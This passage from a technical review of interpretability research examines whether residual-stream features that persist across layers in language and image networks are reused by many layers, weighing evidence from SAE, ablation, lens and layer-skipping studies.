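The SAEs trained on the remainder had fewer items with similar directions. When Poduval and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations at all the chosen layers, one after another, with these SAEs' reconstructions, the loss rose by 0.74–1.09, compared with 1.59–2.37 for ordinary SAEs. They argue that features should correspond to what a model does and not to what it "passively transmits". But the linear maps in their reconstruction still pass on the carried part, so the result doesn't show that later layers could work without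 it.

### Persistence without readers

The main objection to using these measurements as evidence for the hypothesis is that features in a residual stream persist by default, whether or not any layer reads them. Persistence therefore does not show that layers reuse a feature or that training selected it for being useful.

The steering experiment in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) is consistent with this. It starts with a feature at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B that strongly influences the model's behaviour. Adding the feature's direction to the residual stream at earlier layers had a comparable effect. The simplest explanation is that the stream carried the added direction to layer 28, though the layers in between may also have responded to it.

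Because skip connections copy features forward by default, some persistence across layers is expected. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares features at the first two layers with pairs of random directions. Features for a single token were 10.7 standard deviations more similar across the two layers than chance, and features with several meanings were 4.0 standard deviations more similar. Copying alone could put both kinds above chance, but it doesn't obviously explain the gap between them. The paper attributes this gap to token identities staying fixed while other features change with context.

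A better baseline would be to add a random direction of the same strength as the feature to the stream and record how many layers it stays readable for. If the feature lasts longer than the random direction, some layers are probably maintaining it. Repeating the test on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the difference comes from training.

Copying can also make ablation experiments misleading. Balcells and colleagues deleted features at one layer and found that next-layer features tended to change more if they correlated more strongly with the deleted feature. Laptev and colleagues tested whether deleting a feature's closest match in an earlier position switched the feature off. Both tests can show that one feature depends on another, but the skip connection alone can create that dependence. If an experimenter deletes the French feature just before layer 20, it will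 be missing just after layer 20 even if layer 20 never reads it.

### Removing a feature for one layer only

An experimenter can rule out the skip connection by removing the French feature from layer 20's input alone, which means taking it out of the stream before the layer and restoring it immediately afterwards. If the feature has strength a and direction v, the stream after the layer is

(x − a·v) + f(x − a·v) + a·v = x + f(x − a·v)

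The normal result is x + f(x), so only layer 20's own output can change. Any rise in the loss is due to layer 20 working without the feature, because the later layers still receive it. Without restoring the feature, the rise would combine the effects on layer 20 and on every later layer that reads it. Repeating the test at each layer would show how many layers read the feature and where its span ends.

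The test needs some controls:

- Removing the feature changes the length of the stream, so normalisation slightly changes how strongly the layer reads everything else. Removing an unrelated feature of the same strength would show how large this effect is.
- Attention can read the French feature from other positions in the text, so the experimenter has to remove it there as well.
- A layer may get the same information from a related feature. Balcells and colleagues warn that deleting one of two redundant features can have no effect even if the model uses both, so the experimenter may have to remove them together.

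Droste and colleagues came close to running this test. They removed features from the stream after layer 7 of Pythia-160M and measured the effect on the layer 8 MLP's own output, so the skip connection can't explain the effect. Of 4,096 pairs, each made up of a stream feature and an MLP output item, 3,765 (91.9%) showed a change of at least two standard deviations, and the median change was 40.6.

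This is good evidence that MLPs read many of the features in the stream. But Droste and colleagues selected the pairs that ranked highest for joint effects on the stream, so the share of all features that MLPs read may be much lower. They also tested only the next layer's MLP. A feature could strongly affect that MLP and then remain in the stream without any later layer reading it.

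## Do later layers refine existing features or compute new ones?

Many MLPs read features already in the stream, but they may use them in different ways. A layer that reads the French feature might combine it with a cooking feature to produce a new "French recipe" feature. It might correct the French feature, for instance by lowering it in an English passage about Paris. Or it might push the prediction towards French words, as dozens of other layers also do. Each of these layers makes slightly different errors, which partly cancel.

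We can call these possibilities composition, refinement and averaging. They predict different results when an experimenter skips a layer, swaps two neighbouring layers or trains a deeper network.

| | Skip a middle layer | Swap two neighbours | Train a deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Later layers lose features they need, and the output breaks | One layer runs before its input exists | Extra layers build features that shallower networks lack |
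| Refinement | The estimate gets slightly worse, and later layers respond to the change | Little changes | Each layer takes a smaller step along the same route |
| Averaging | One of many contributions is missing, and the other layers carry on as before | Almost nothing changes | More layers do the same job, with less error overall |

The French feature is broadly useful if twenty layers compute different things from it, but it has only one use if they all make the same small adjustment with it.

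### Refinement in image networks

Researchers proposed refinement to explain why image networks with skip connections survive the loss of almost any layer. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, argued that such a network works in stages. Within a stage, successive blocks (a block is a few layers with one skip connection around them) estimate the same features more and more accurately. The features change only between stages. If a unit has the value a_k after block k and is heading for the value A, then

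average of (a_k − A) over all inputs = 0

Individual estimates may be far off, but they are right on average. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network. In three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero, and the spread of the errors shrank with each block.

The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody knows the true A, so the natural stand-in is the unit's value at the end of the stage. But if every block added an independent random number with mean zero, the difference from that final value would also average zero, and its variance would fall with each block.

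Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, defined refinement by its effect on the loss. If F_j(h_j) is what block j adds to the activations h_j, and each addition is small, then

final loss ≈ loss at block i + the sum of F_j(h_j)·∇loss(h_j) over the later blocks

The gradient ∇loss points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Training therefore favours blocks whose outputs point against it, as if each block took a step of gradient descent on the activations. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the outputs did point against the gradient, most strongly in the later blocks. In two of the four designs, the first few blocks changed the activations greatly, and removing them ruined the predictions. Removing most of the later blocks made little difference. The last blocks often corrected borderline images, where shifting the probability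 by less than 10% would change the answer.

Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks learn new representations and later ones refine them. But a block can also lower the loss by writing a new feature, so an update that points against the loss gradient doesn't show that the block refined an existing one.

### Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

In a language model, the running estimate might be the prediction of the next token. Researchers can test this by reading a prediction from the middle of the network. Suppose a French text breaks off after "une baguette de", and the model's final prediction is "pain". The simplest method, the logit lens, works as follows:

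1. Run the model and take the residual stream h after layer 20, at the last position in the text.
2. Normalise h in the way the model normalises the stream after its last layer.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities, and look up "pain".

In symbols, the scores are

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h)·W_U

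The model computes its output from h plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens leaves out those additions, which amounts to skipping every layer after layer 20.

The logit lens can go wrong if later layers add the same vector on every input, or if features change direction between layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the logit lens gave some tokens far too much probability. At most layers, its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model differ by less than 0.01 bits.

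Their tuned lens, which Lawson and colleagues used to allow for features that change direction, corrects for both problems:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A·h + b)

The matrix A corrects for the change of direction, and b stands in for the average of what the later layers add. Belrose and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained A and b so that the lens's output would match the model's final prediction. They didn't train on the correct next token, because the lens might then have learned to make predictions that the model doesn't make.

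In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the predictions read this way tended to improve smoothly with depth. A lens trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on its neighbours, so nearby layers represent much of their information in similar directions. Both results are consistent with later layers refining existing features.

Some tokens seem to need more layers than others. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early layers favour common tokens and that later layers replace many of these predictions with ones that fit the context. Function words such as "the" are settled early, while content words, facts and reasoning need later layers. The early predictions may partly reflect the method, though, because a trained lens that gets little information from a layer does best by favouring common tokens, whether or not the model itself favours them.

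Both lenses track the prediction, not the features behind it. If layer 30 computes a new "French recipe" feature that makes "pain" more likely, the lenses show only that the prediction improved. A running total of many independent contributions would also approach its final value gradually, so smooth convergence doesn't distinguish refinement from averaging.

### Skipping and swapping layers

Experiments that change the network are more informative. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, began by writing out what skip connections do. For two blocks,

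y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

With two blocks, the input can go through both, through either one alone or through neither, which makes four paths. Each further block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks give 2ⁿ.

Veit and colleagues then removed blocks from a 54-block residual network trained on images. Removing a single block barely affected accuracy, unless it was one of the few that change the image's resolution. In a 15-layer plain network, which has only one path, removing any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Removing more blocks from the residual network, or shuffling them, increased the error gradually. Removing ten blocks left only about one path in a thousand (2⁴⁴ of 2⁵⁴), but the error was still only around 20%.

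Short paths help explain this resilience, since a path through 10 of 54 blocks has an 81% chance of surviving the removal of a random block. Veit and colleagues estimate that almost all the gradient that reaches the start of the network during training comes through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. They retrained the network with 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so that it trained only on short paths. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% for normal training.

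These results are evidence against a hierarchy in which each of the 54 blocks builds on the one before. They are still compatible with substantial composition, because a path through ten blocks can build features in ten steps.

#### An exact version of the ensemble

The paths are not really separate networks. In the formula above, f₂ receives the sum y₀ + f₁(y₀) and, being nonlinear, can't process the two parts independently. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, worked out what the network computes instead. They multiplied each block's output by a number λ and expanded the whole stack in powers of λ:

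R(z) = z + λ·Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ²·Σ F′ⱼ(z)·Fᵢ(z) + …

Here z is the input to the first block, and the second sum covers every pair in which block i comes before block j. In the λ terms, each block acts on z alone. The λ² terms describe how block j responds to block i's output, where F′ⱼ is the Jacobian of Fⱼ. These are therefore the lowest-order terms in which one block uses another's features.

With 50 blocks, there are 50 terms in λ and 1,225 in λ². Skipping one block removes 2% of the λ terms, 4% of the λ² terms and 20% of the terms that involve ten blocks. If skipping a block barely hurts a network's performance, the network must therefore depend mostly on terms that involve few blocks, though its blocks may still interact.

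The number of terms grows so fast with depth that the output can explode, which is why, according to Dherin and Munn, deep residual networks have needed normalisation. Setting λ to 1/n turns the first sum into an average over n blocks. The 1,225 pairs together then have a weight of 0.49, against 1 for the single blocks, so composition could still matter a good deal if the terms are similar in size. Test accuracy was higher with λ near 1/√n, which gives the pairs even more weight. Ordinary transformers rely on normalisation instead of a small λ, so the first few terms describe them well only where each layer adds little to the stream.

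#### Language models

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) removed single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their accuracy without retraining, but removing the first layer made their predictions useless. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than removing one, as both refinement and averaging predict.

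Lad and colleagues suggest that models work in four overlapping stages. The earliest layers join tokens into words and names, the next layers build features, those in the second half turn the features into predictions, and the last layers remove what is no longer needed. On this account, composition and averaging both occur, at different depths.

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) describes a harsher test, in which the middle layers of models such as Llama 2 7B all ran on the same input and the experimenters averaged their outputs. Performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, where the models did much worse. Layers that run in parallel can't use one another's outputs, so this is some evidence that maths depends more than the other tasks on later layers building on the results of earlier ones.

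### Do harder problems use more layers?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts looked for composition where it seemed most likely, running most of their tests on Llama 3.1 70B with ten GSM8K problems. They repeated the main tests on other Llama and Qwen models. Layers in the second half add little to the residual stream relative to its size, and skipping one of them barely changes the outputs of later layers.

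For each later layer, they measured the effect of the skip as

length of the change in the layer's output / length of its normal output

They kept the largest value over all tokens and problems, so that a connection would count even if the model rarely used it. Even these largest values were low in the second half, which fits averaging better than refinement, because a layer that corrects an estimate should respond when the estimate changes. But the measure covers a layer's whole output, so it would miss a layer that uses an earlier feature for only a small part of that output.

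Next they skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had hardly any effect, except for a few layers near the top. Features written in the second half seem to serve mainly the prediction at their own position. Predictions read with the logit lens also began to approach the final prediction around the start of the second half.

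Some layers do use the output of much earlier layers. Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's output from a later layer's input and left the rest of the run unchanged. The effect stood out for a few pairs of layers, not all of them close together. This is direct evidence that layers can depend on distant ones, though it doesn't identify the features involved or show whether other layers use them too.

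#### Problems with several steps

If a model solves a problem by composition, a later step needs the result of an earlier one and has to happen in a later layer. Problems with more steps should then depend more on late layers. Csordás and colleagues summarised this dependence in a "depth score":

d = (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + … + L·e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L)

where e_l is the effect of layer l on later layers at future tokens. In a three-layer network with effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is 1.67. If the effects are 1, 2 and 3, it rises to 2.33.

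The score didn't rise with the number of facts a question required or with the difficulty of a maths problem, with 20 examples tested at each level. A separate test on Llama 3.1 8B replaced the stream at one token with an uninformative average, one layer at a time. In an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the network, and later steps of the calculation didn't use deeper layers than earlier steps. The results for a question that combines two facts were less clear.

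This is good evidence that these models don't use more layers for harder problems. It is weaker evidence that they don't compose features, because a model that runs the same fixed sequence of steps on every input would also have a flat depth score.

#### Comparing a shallow model with a deep one

Csordás and colleagues also tested what extra layers add. They trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the deeper, separately trained Qwen 2.5 14B. If the larger model used its extra layers for new features, those layers should be hard to predict from the smaller model. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. The researchers concluded that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers.

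Part of this match is expected, because both models start from tokens and end with predictions, so their first and last layers should correspond whatever happens in between. A good fit can also miss many weak features, as it can with linear maps between layers of a single model. The result therefore shows that the two models go through broadly similar stages, but the large model could still compute many features that the small one lacks.

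Training may matter more than the architecture. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation did use later layers, even in a standard transformer. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that models also depend more on their later layers if they gain layers during training or apply the same layers repeatedly.

### Why averaging makes loss fall with depth

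Averaging makes a numerical prediction about depth. Suppose n layers all estimate the same quantity, and their errors e₁, e₂, …, e_n are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The error of their average is

(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_n)/n

Variances of independent errors add, so the sum of n errors, each with variance 1, has variance n. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves 1/n. With 4 layers the variance is 0.25, and with 50 it is 0.02. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should also fall as 1/n.

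Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, looked for this relation in about 200 training runs of the Chinchilla models, a well-known series built to study the effects of scale. They fitted the loss as a sum of separate terms for width w, number of layers n and number of training tokens D:

loss = c₁/w^α + c₂/n^β + c₃/D^γ + a constant

The fit gave a depth exponent of β = 1.2 ± 0.3. Excluding the first and last layers from the count, because they behave differently, gave 1.1 ± 0.2. Both values are compatible with 1/n. However, the Chinchilla models are not ideal for separating the effects of depth and width, because the deeper models are also wider. Their depth grows roughly as w^0.67, so a depth term of 1/n^1.2 looks much like a width term of 1/w^0.8, which is close to the fitted width term of 1/w^0.98.

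Liu and colleagues also measured how far each layer rotates the residual stream. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers each rotated it by nearly 90 degrees, and most middle layers by about 26. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. For the rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, the stream stopped changing early. In deeper models, each middle layer rotated the stream less, roughly in inverse proportion to the model's depth. If deeper models added levels of features on top of those in shallower models, the early layers should rotate the stream by the same amount at any depth.

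#### Averaging or smooth refinement?

Smaller steps are consistent with both refinement and averaging, but Liu and colleagues argue that smooth refinement should make the loss fall much faster with depth. If n layers approximate a smooth path, each step has an error of about 1/n². Independent errors of that size add up to about √n/n² = 1/n^1.5, and squaring this gives a loss of about 1/n³. Doubling the depth would then divide this part of the loss by eight, whereas averaging would only halve it.

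To check this, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer one. When all 128 layers had the same weights, which makes the path smooth, the exponent approached 3 with enough training. When each layer had its own random weights, the exponent stayed close to 1, as in the Chinchilla models. But it was also near 1 early in training for networks imitating the smooth path, so an exponent near 1 doesn't by itself rule out a smooth path.

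Their other evidence is that successive layers of language models change the stream in nearly perpendicular directions, whereas changes along a smooth path would point in similar directions. Averaging doesn't easily explain perpendicular changes either. If neighbouring layers made the same contribution with independent errors, their outputs should point partly the same way, unless the errors were much larger than the contribution. Layers that each wrote a different feature would also produce perpendicular changes.

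Liu and colleagues accept that other mechanisms could explain their results, and that composition may still occur between groups of layers. They gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", disrupted the tokens of the name, and then restored the undisturbed activations one point at a time. Restoring activations in two separate groups of layers helped to recover "Seattle". The earlier group seems to retrieve information about the Space Needle, and the later group seems to pick out the city. A deeper model might have the same groups with more layers in each, in which case it would compose between groups and average within them.

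### Many readers but few uses

Features could be reused across layers because groups of layers do similar work, even if carrying a feature had no downside. If twenty layers help turn the French feature into a prediction, they all read it. Refinement also produces reuse, since a layer must read a feature to correct it. Neither process requires the feature to be broadly useful. Twenty layers could read a feature for Basque place names and all contribute to one rare prediction.

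The number of layers that read a feature can therefore exaggerate how useful it is. If twenty independent estimates each have variance 1, losing one raises the variance of their average only from 0.050 to 0.053. Hiding the French feature from one layer at a time might show that twenty layers use it, but that each benefits only slightly. Hiding it from all twenty at once would measure its total contribution, which has to justify carrying the feature.

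Averaging doesn't even clearly favour one widely read French feature over several separate detectors. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is

1/n + r·(1 − 1/n)

With 50 layers whose errors have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, the variance of the average error is 0.118 times that of a single layer, about six times the value for independent errors. If layer 5 mistakes an Italian passage for French, every later layer that uses its French feature inherits the mistake, and adding more such layers doesn't help. Separate detectors would make less correlated mistakes, but they would need more weights.

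Comparing models of different depths would help show how much reuse comes from similar layers. If a model with twice as many layers has twice as many readers per feature, and those readers affect the same predictions, the extra readers are probably repeating work. If they affect different predictions, the feature has gained new uses.

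## Are the features that last also the most widely used?

If carrying a feature across layers has a downside, and use by many components helps offset it, then long-lasting features should be used by more components than short-lived ones. Three studies come close to testing this, but none counts the components that use each feature, and each defines "lasting" differently.

Stecher and colleagues followed features through the training of two small language models. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, 2026) did the same for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and tracked the layers at which each feature was detectable. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, 2024) had earlier measured how many layers of an image network a feature can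 be read from and how much it contributes to the network's output.

| Network | A feature lasts if | Measure of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Two Pythia language models | it reappears in the same layer at later points in training | rise in loss after removing a group of features |
| Small vision transformer | it stays detectable, at whatever layer, for much of training | none |
| ResNet50, an image network | a linear readout finds it at many layers of the same network | average contribution to the score of the predicted class |

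The hypothesis is about persistence across layers, which only Fel and colleagues measured directly.

### Do broad features survive training better?

Stecher and colleagues trained separate SAEs at four layers of Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, and at four layers of Pythia-410M, which has 24. They did this for seven saved copies of each model, from the untrained network to the final one after 143,000 steps.

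Broad features, as measured by the entropy of their firing patterns, were far more likely to survive. Among the features present in Pythia-160M after 1,000 steps, 43% of the broadest quarter lasted to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In Pythia-410M the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

The counting rules probably explain part of this gap. A feature counts as present only if it is active on at least 100 tokens (0.5%) of a fixed sample of 20,000. A feature active on 110 tokens is therefore no longer counted if it loses 11 of them, but one active on 2,000 can lose nearly three-quarters of them and still pass the matching threshold, a correlation of 0.5.

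The SAEs may explain more of the link between how long features last and how widely they are used. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Only 42% of the features in one had a counterpart in the other. With nine SAEs, the most frequently active features tended to appear in all of them, though with many exceptions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Features that reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for features that reappeared in at most 5%. A newly trained SAE is therefore more likely to recover a frequently active feature than a rare one, even if the model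 hasn't changed.

Stecher and colleagues trained a new SAE for each saved copy, so a feature could seem to die because the next SAE missed it. Lasting from step 1,000 to the end takes five matches in a row. Suppose that the model never changed, and that each new SAE had an 84.5% chance of finding a broad feature again and a 36% chance of finding a narrow one. The apparent survival rates would be

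0.845⁵ ≈ 43% and 0.36⁵ ≈ 0.6%

These chances are illustrative and assume the SAEs are independent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most features reappear in nearly every SAE or in almost none. But the survival rates would look the same if 43% of broad features and hardly any narrow ones were reproducible. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other random seeds and with better-trained SAEs, and the number of long-lived features varied by at most 12% between seeds. This shows that the totals are repeatable, but it doesn't show how many of the deaths are false.

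#### The fifty long-lived features

Most of the study concerns a smaller group, which Stecher and colleagues call "persistent carriers". A member must be stable in at least four of the six copies saved after the start. The name does not refer to carrying features across layers. Pythia-160M has 51 persistent carriers and Pythia-410M has 49.

This rule can't be the whole definition. Pythia-160M had about 3,200 features after 1,000 steps, so 43% of the broadest quarter is about 340, yet only 37 members of the group appear in all six copies. According to an appendix, members are also "root-level", meaning that each contains at least ten other features. One feature contains another if it is active on most of the tokens where the other is active. If root level was a requirement, it could explain the difference of about 300. The researchers would then have selected the group partly for breadth,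 so its breadth would not be a finding. The same concern applies to their predictor, which used firing patterns at step 1,000 and ranked a future member above a non-member about 80% of the time, relying mainly on breadth and containment.

About a third of the features in the group were already weakly active in the untrained networks, before any layer could have learned to read them, so their initial activity can't have come from being read.

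### What happens when the long-lived features are removed?

Stecher and colleagues measured the importance of each group of about 50 features by removing the whole group at all four layers at once, replacing each feature's activity with its average. They recorded the resulting rise in loss in nats. A rise of 0.9 nats means the probability the model gives to the correct token typically falls to about 41% of what it was. The table shows the rise for each group, with 95% intervals.

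| Group removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Short-lived features that contain many others | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Features that contain no others | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Most features that contain no others are narrow, but the researchers chose ones that were active about as often as the long-lived features. The Pythia-160M result therefore suggests that being active on many tokens isn't enough to make a feature important.

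In Pythia-160M, the intervals for the long-lived and short-lived groups overlap. If the two estimates were independent, the difference of 0.33 nats would be only about 1.3 standard errors. Both groups were tested on the same passages, so comparing them passage by passage might have given a clearer answer. In Pythia-410M, the difference is clear and appeared in every repeat with a different seed. However, features that contain no others mattered more in this model than short-lived features that contain many, which reverses the order in Pythia-160M.

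Stecher and colleagues also report that removing the long-lived features of Pythia-160M did about 91 times as much harm as removing the features that contain no others. However, the denominator of this ratio can't be distinguished from zero. At the upper end of the denominator's interval, 0.12, the ratio would be 7.5, and a negative denominator would make it meaningless. In Pythia-410M the ratio is about 2.

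The way SAEs find features could also explain even the clear difference in Pythia-410M. Gerasimov and colleagues compared features that appear in nearly every SAE with features that appear in one and almost no others. They removed four of the unreproducible features for each reproducible one, which more than made up for the difference in how often they were active. Removing the reproducible features still did much more damage. A feature has to appear in several SAEs to count as long-lived, so we would expect the long-lived group to matter more even if all the model's own features lasted equally long.

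#### Which long-lived features matter?

An appendix to the Pythia study splits the smaller model's 51 long-lived features by how confidently a language model could label them. Nineteen had low-confidence labels or looked like noise. Many of these respond to fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, to the symbol that replaces unreadable characters, or to separators in web pages. Removing all 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats. Removing the other 32, which include features for discourse markers and word endings, raised it by 0.001, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.17.

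Stecher and colleagues argue that their result holds even without the 19, but the other 32 have no measurable effect. The interval for the 19 is also wide, from 0.06 to 2.55, which suggests that a few of the 32 test passages account for much of the damage. A feature that marks half of a Chinese character could help a lot in predicting the other half without being useful to many layers.

Late in Pythia-160M's training, the number of active features that the SAEs found at its last layer fell from 612 to 39. Replacing that layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with their average. The baseline for the removal experiment seems to include this SAE. If so, all the Pythia-160M figures describe a model that was already damaged. The last layer tested in Pythia-410M showed no such failure, so the larger model's results deserve more weight.

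Removing features one at a time showed no difference in effect per activation between features that contain many others and features that contain none. Their total effects may still differ. In Pythia-410M, the median feature that contains many others is active on 4.8% of tokens, compared with 0.9% for the median feature that contains none. If their effects per activation are equal, the broader feature has about five times the total effect, regardless of how long either lasts.

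#### Do the links between layers show reuse?

In the final Pythia-160M, 64% of active features were connected to a long-lived feature, directly or through other features. These connections show that features are active together, not that one uses another's output. In one of the paper's examples, a layer 8 feature for words such as "Although" and "Despite" has 15 direct descendants in the hierarchy, but eight of them are in layers 2 and 5, which run before layer 8 and so can't use its output.

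Linked features point in more similar directions than unlinked features from the same two layers. In Pythia-410M, the median similarity was 4.3 times as high. But skip connections copy directions forward by default, which would produce the same pattern.

*Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether layers depend on one another, by isolating the part of the computation that layers produce only in combination. In Pythia-410M, this part grew during training and became concentrated in a band of layers not far from the input. This is consistent with layers increasingly using each other's output, but it doesn't show which features they use or whether those features last.

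### Do features move to earlier layers during training?

Järve and colleagues trained a 12-layer vision transformer on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for 300 epochs (passes through the training images). They then drew a map for each feature, with layers on one axis and epochs on the other:

1. Choose a layer and an epoch, train an SAE there, and record how active one of its items is on each test image.
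2. At other layers and epochs, look for the same pattern of activity in two ways. One is to apply the original SAE to the activations there. The other is to find the best match in a new SAE trained there.
3. Fill in the map with the higher of the two rank correlations, and blank out every score below half the feature's highest score outside the starting cell.

A feature's centre at a given epoch is the average layer number of the layers that remain, with slightly more weight on layers with higher scores. Its drift is the difference between its centre at the end of its life and its centre at the start.

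Features drifted mainly towards earlier layers, and mostly in the first part of training. Where the drift was strongest, it averaged about 2.5 layers. No more than about 4% of the features from any starting point moved towards deeper layers. The deeper layers settled sooner and more firmly than the early ones.

A feature's centre can move towards earlier layers while the feature remains in the later ones. Suppose a feature is at first equally detectable at layers 8 to 11, so its centre is 9.5. If training makes it detectable from layer 3 onwards and the skip connections carry it to layer 11, its centre moves to 7. The centre has moved only 2.5 layers, but the feature now starts five layers earlier and spans nine layers instead of four.

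Järve and colleagues classify a feature as "spread" if its activity covers more than about three and a half layers by an entropy measure, and they exclude spread features from their percentages of moving features. Their figure of 4% therefore describes features concentrated in a few layers, not the long-span features that matter most to the hypothesis.

Features in the early layers also tended to remain detectable for longer during training, even though their position shifted. Similarly, in Pythia-160M, 29 of the 51 long-lived features were in layer 2, 16 in layer 5 and 6 in layer 8. More layers could use an early feature, which might help it survive. But early features also depend more directly on the input, which stays the same throughout training, and this could keep them stable whether or not later layers use them.

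The network was very small, with 192 dimensions, and Järve and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds. They also stopped training the SAEs at a fixed point instead of waiting for them to converge, because they lacked the computing power. In a second network, trained on ten broad classes, features again moved towards earlier layers, but this mainly affected the later layers, whereas in the ImageNet network it mainly affected the early ones.

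The study also covers only the classification token, an extra position where the network collects information for its final answer. This token starts out the same for every image and gets its information from the patches through attention. A feature that appears in the token earlier may have been in the patches all along, and attention may now just be copying it over sooner.

The evidence from language models is mixed. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) describes a "deep-to-shallow" pattern when models learn new facts. The middle and deep layers first learn to extract a fact, and the lower layers later enrich their representations of the fact's subject. This resembles the movement in the vision transformer, although it concerns the order in which layers learn rather than the movement of single features. *Layer by Layer* (2025), however, found that Pythia's early layers change little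 after the initial phase of training and that its middle layers change most.

### Are important features readable from more layers?

Fel and colleagues studied ResNet50, a convolutional network with skip connections, trained on ImageNet. They extracted 10,000 features from its next-to-last layer, using a dictionary method similar in purpose to an SAE. For each feature, they fitted a linear readout at each of n points in the network and measured R², the share of the feature's variation that the readout predicts. If the feature's values have a variance of 1, its complexity is

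K = 1 − (R₁² + R₂² + … + R_n²)/n

With ten points, a feature with an R² of 0.9 at all of them has a complexity of 0.1. A feature with the same R² at the last point, but unreadable before it, has a complexity of 0.91. A feature is "simple" in this sense if it persists, or is at least available, across many layers. Features for grass and sky were among the simplest, and features for whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

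Importance is easy to calculate at the next-to-last layer, because each class score is a weighted sum of the features there. Fel and colleagues defined a feature's importance as its average absolute contribution to the score. After one epoch, importance had no clear relation to complexity, but by the end of training, after 90 epochs, the important features tended to be simple.

This is the most direct evidence that features available across many layers are also more useful. But part of the relation may come from how often features are active. A feature active on 10% of images has ten times the average contribution of an equally strong feature active on 1%. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this could help explain why important features become simpler.

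The importance measure also covers only a feature's use in the final class scores. All 10,000 features come from the end of the network, so the sample leaves out any feature that several middle layers use but later layers drop.

Less persistent features weren't dispensable either. Removing the most complex features step by step noticeably reduced accuracy, although most of them contributed little individually.

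#### Which features travel along the skip connections?

Fel and colleagues then compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex. At each block, they measured how closely a feature's values matched the activations carried by the skip connection and those added by the block. After the third block, the skip connections already carried nearly all the information for simple features. Complex features built up gradually, through both the skip connections and the blocks. A second experiment, with another trained ResNet50 and a different measure, showed the same trend.

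A sky feature may therefore appear early and reach the end of the network with little change. If only the final class scores use it, the network carries it through many layers that don't, which any pressure against carrying features should discourage. Yet simple features like this were on average more important than complex ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the blocks in between use the sky feature, so we can't tell whether it stays available because it is widely used or because it is easy to copy.

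#### Do important features become available earlier?

Features of the final network that were readable at early layers also tended to become readable early in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. In this network, how long a feature lasts across layers is therefore related to how long it lasts across training, but either one accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of 10,000 features at every epoch to see how importance develops. The average complexity of each set rose quickly and then levelled off, but the average for the most important 1% of features fell during training. They compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling at earlier layers.

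The 100 most important features may differ from one epoch to another, though. If the network relied on whiskers to recognise cats after 20 epochs and on fur colour after 90, the average complexity of its important features would fall without either feature moving. Järve and colleagues tracked individual features and found that they moved earlier, but didn't measure their importance. Neither study shows that important features move earlier more often than unimportant ones.

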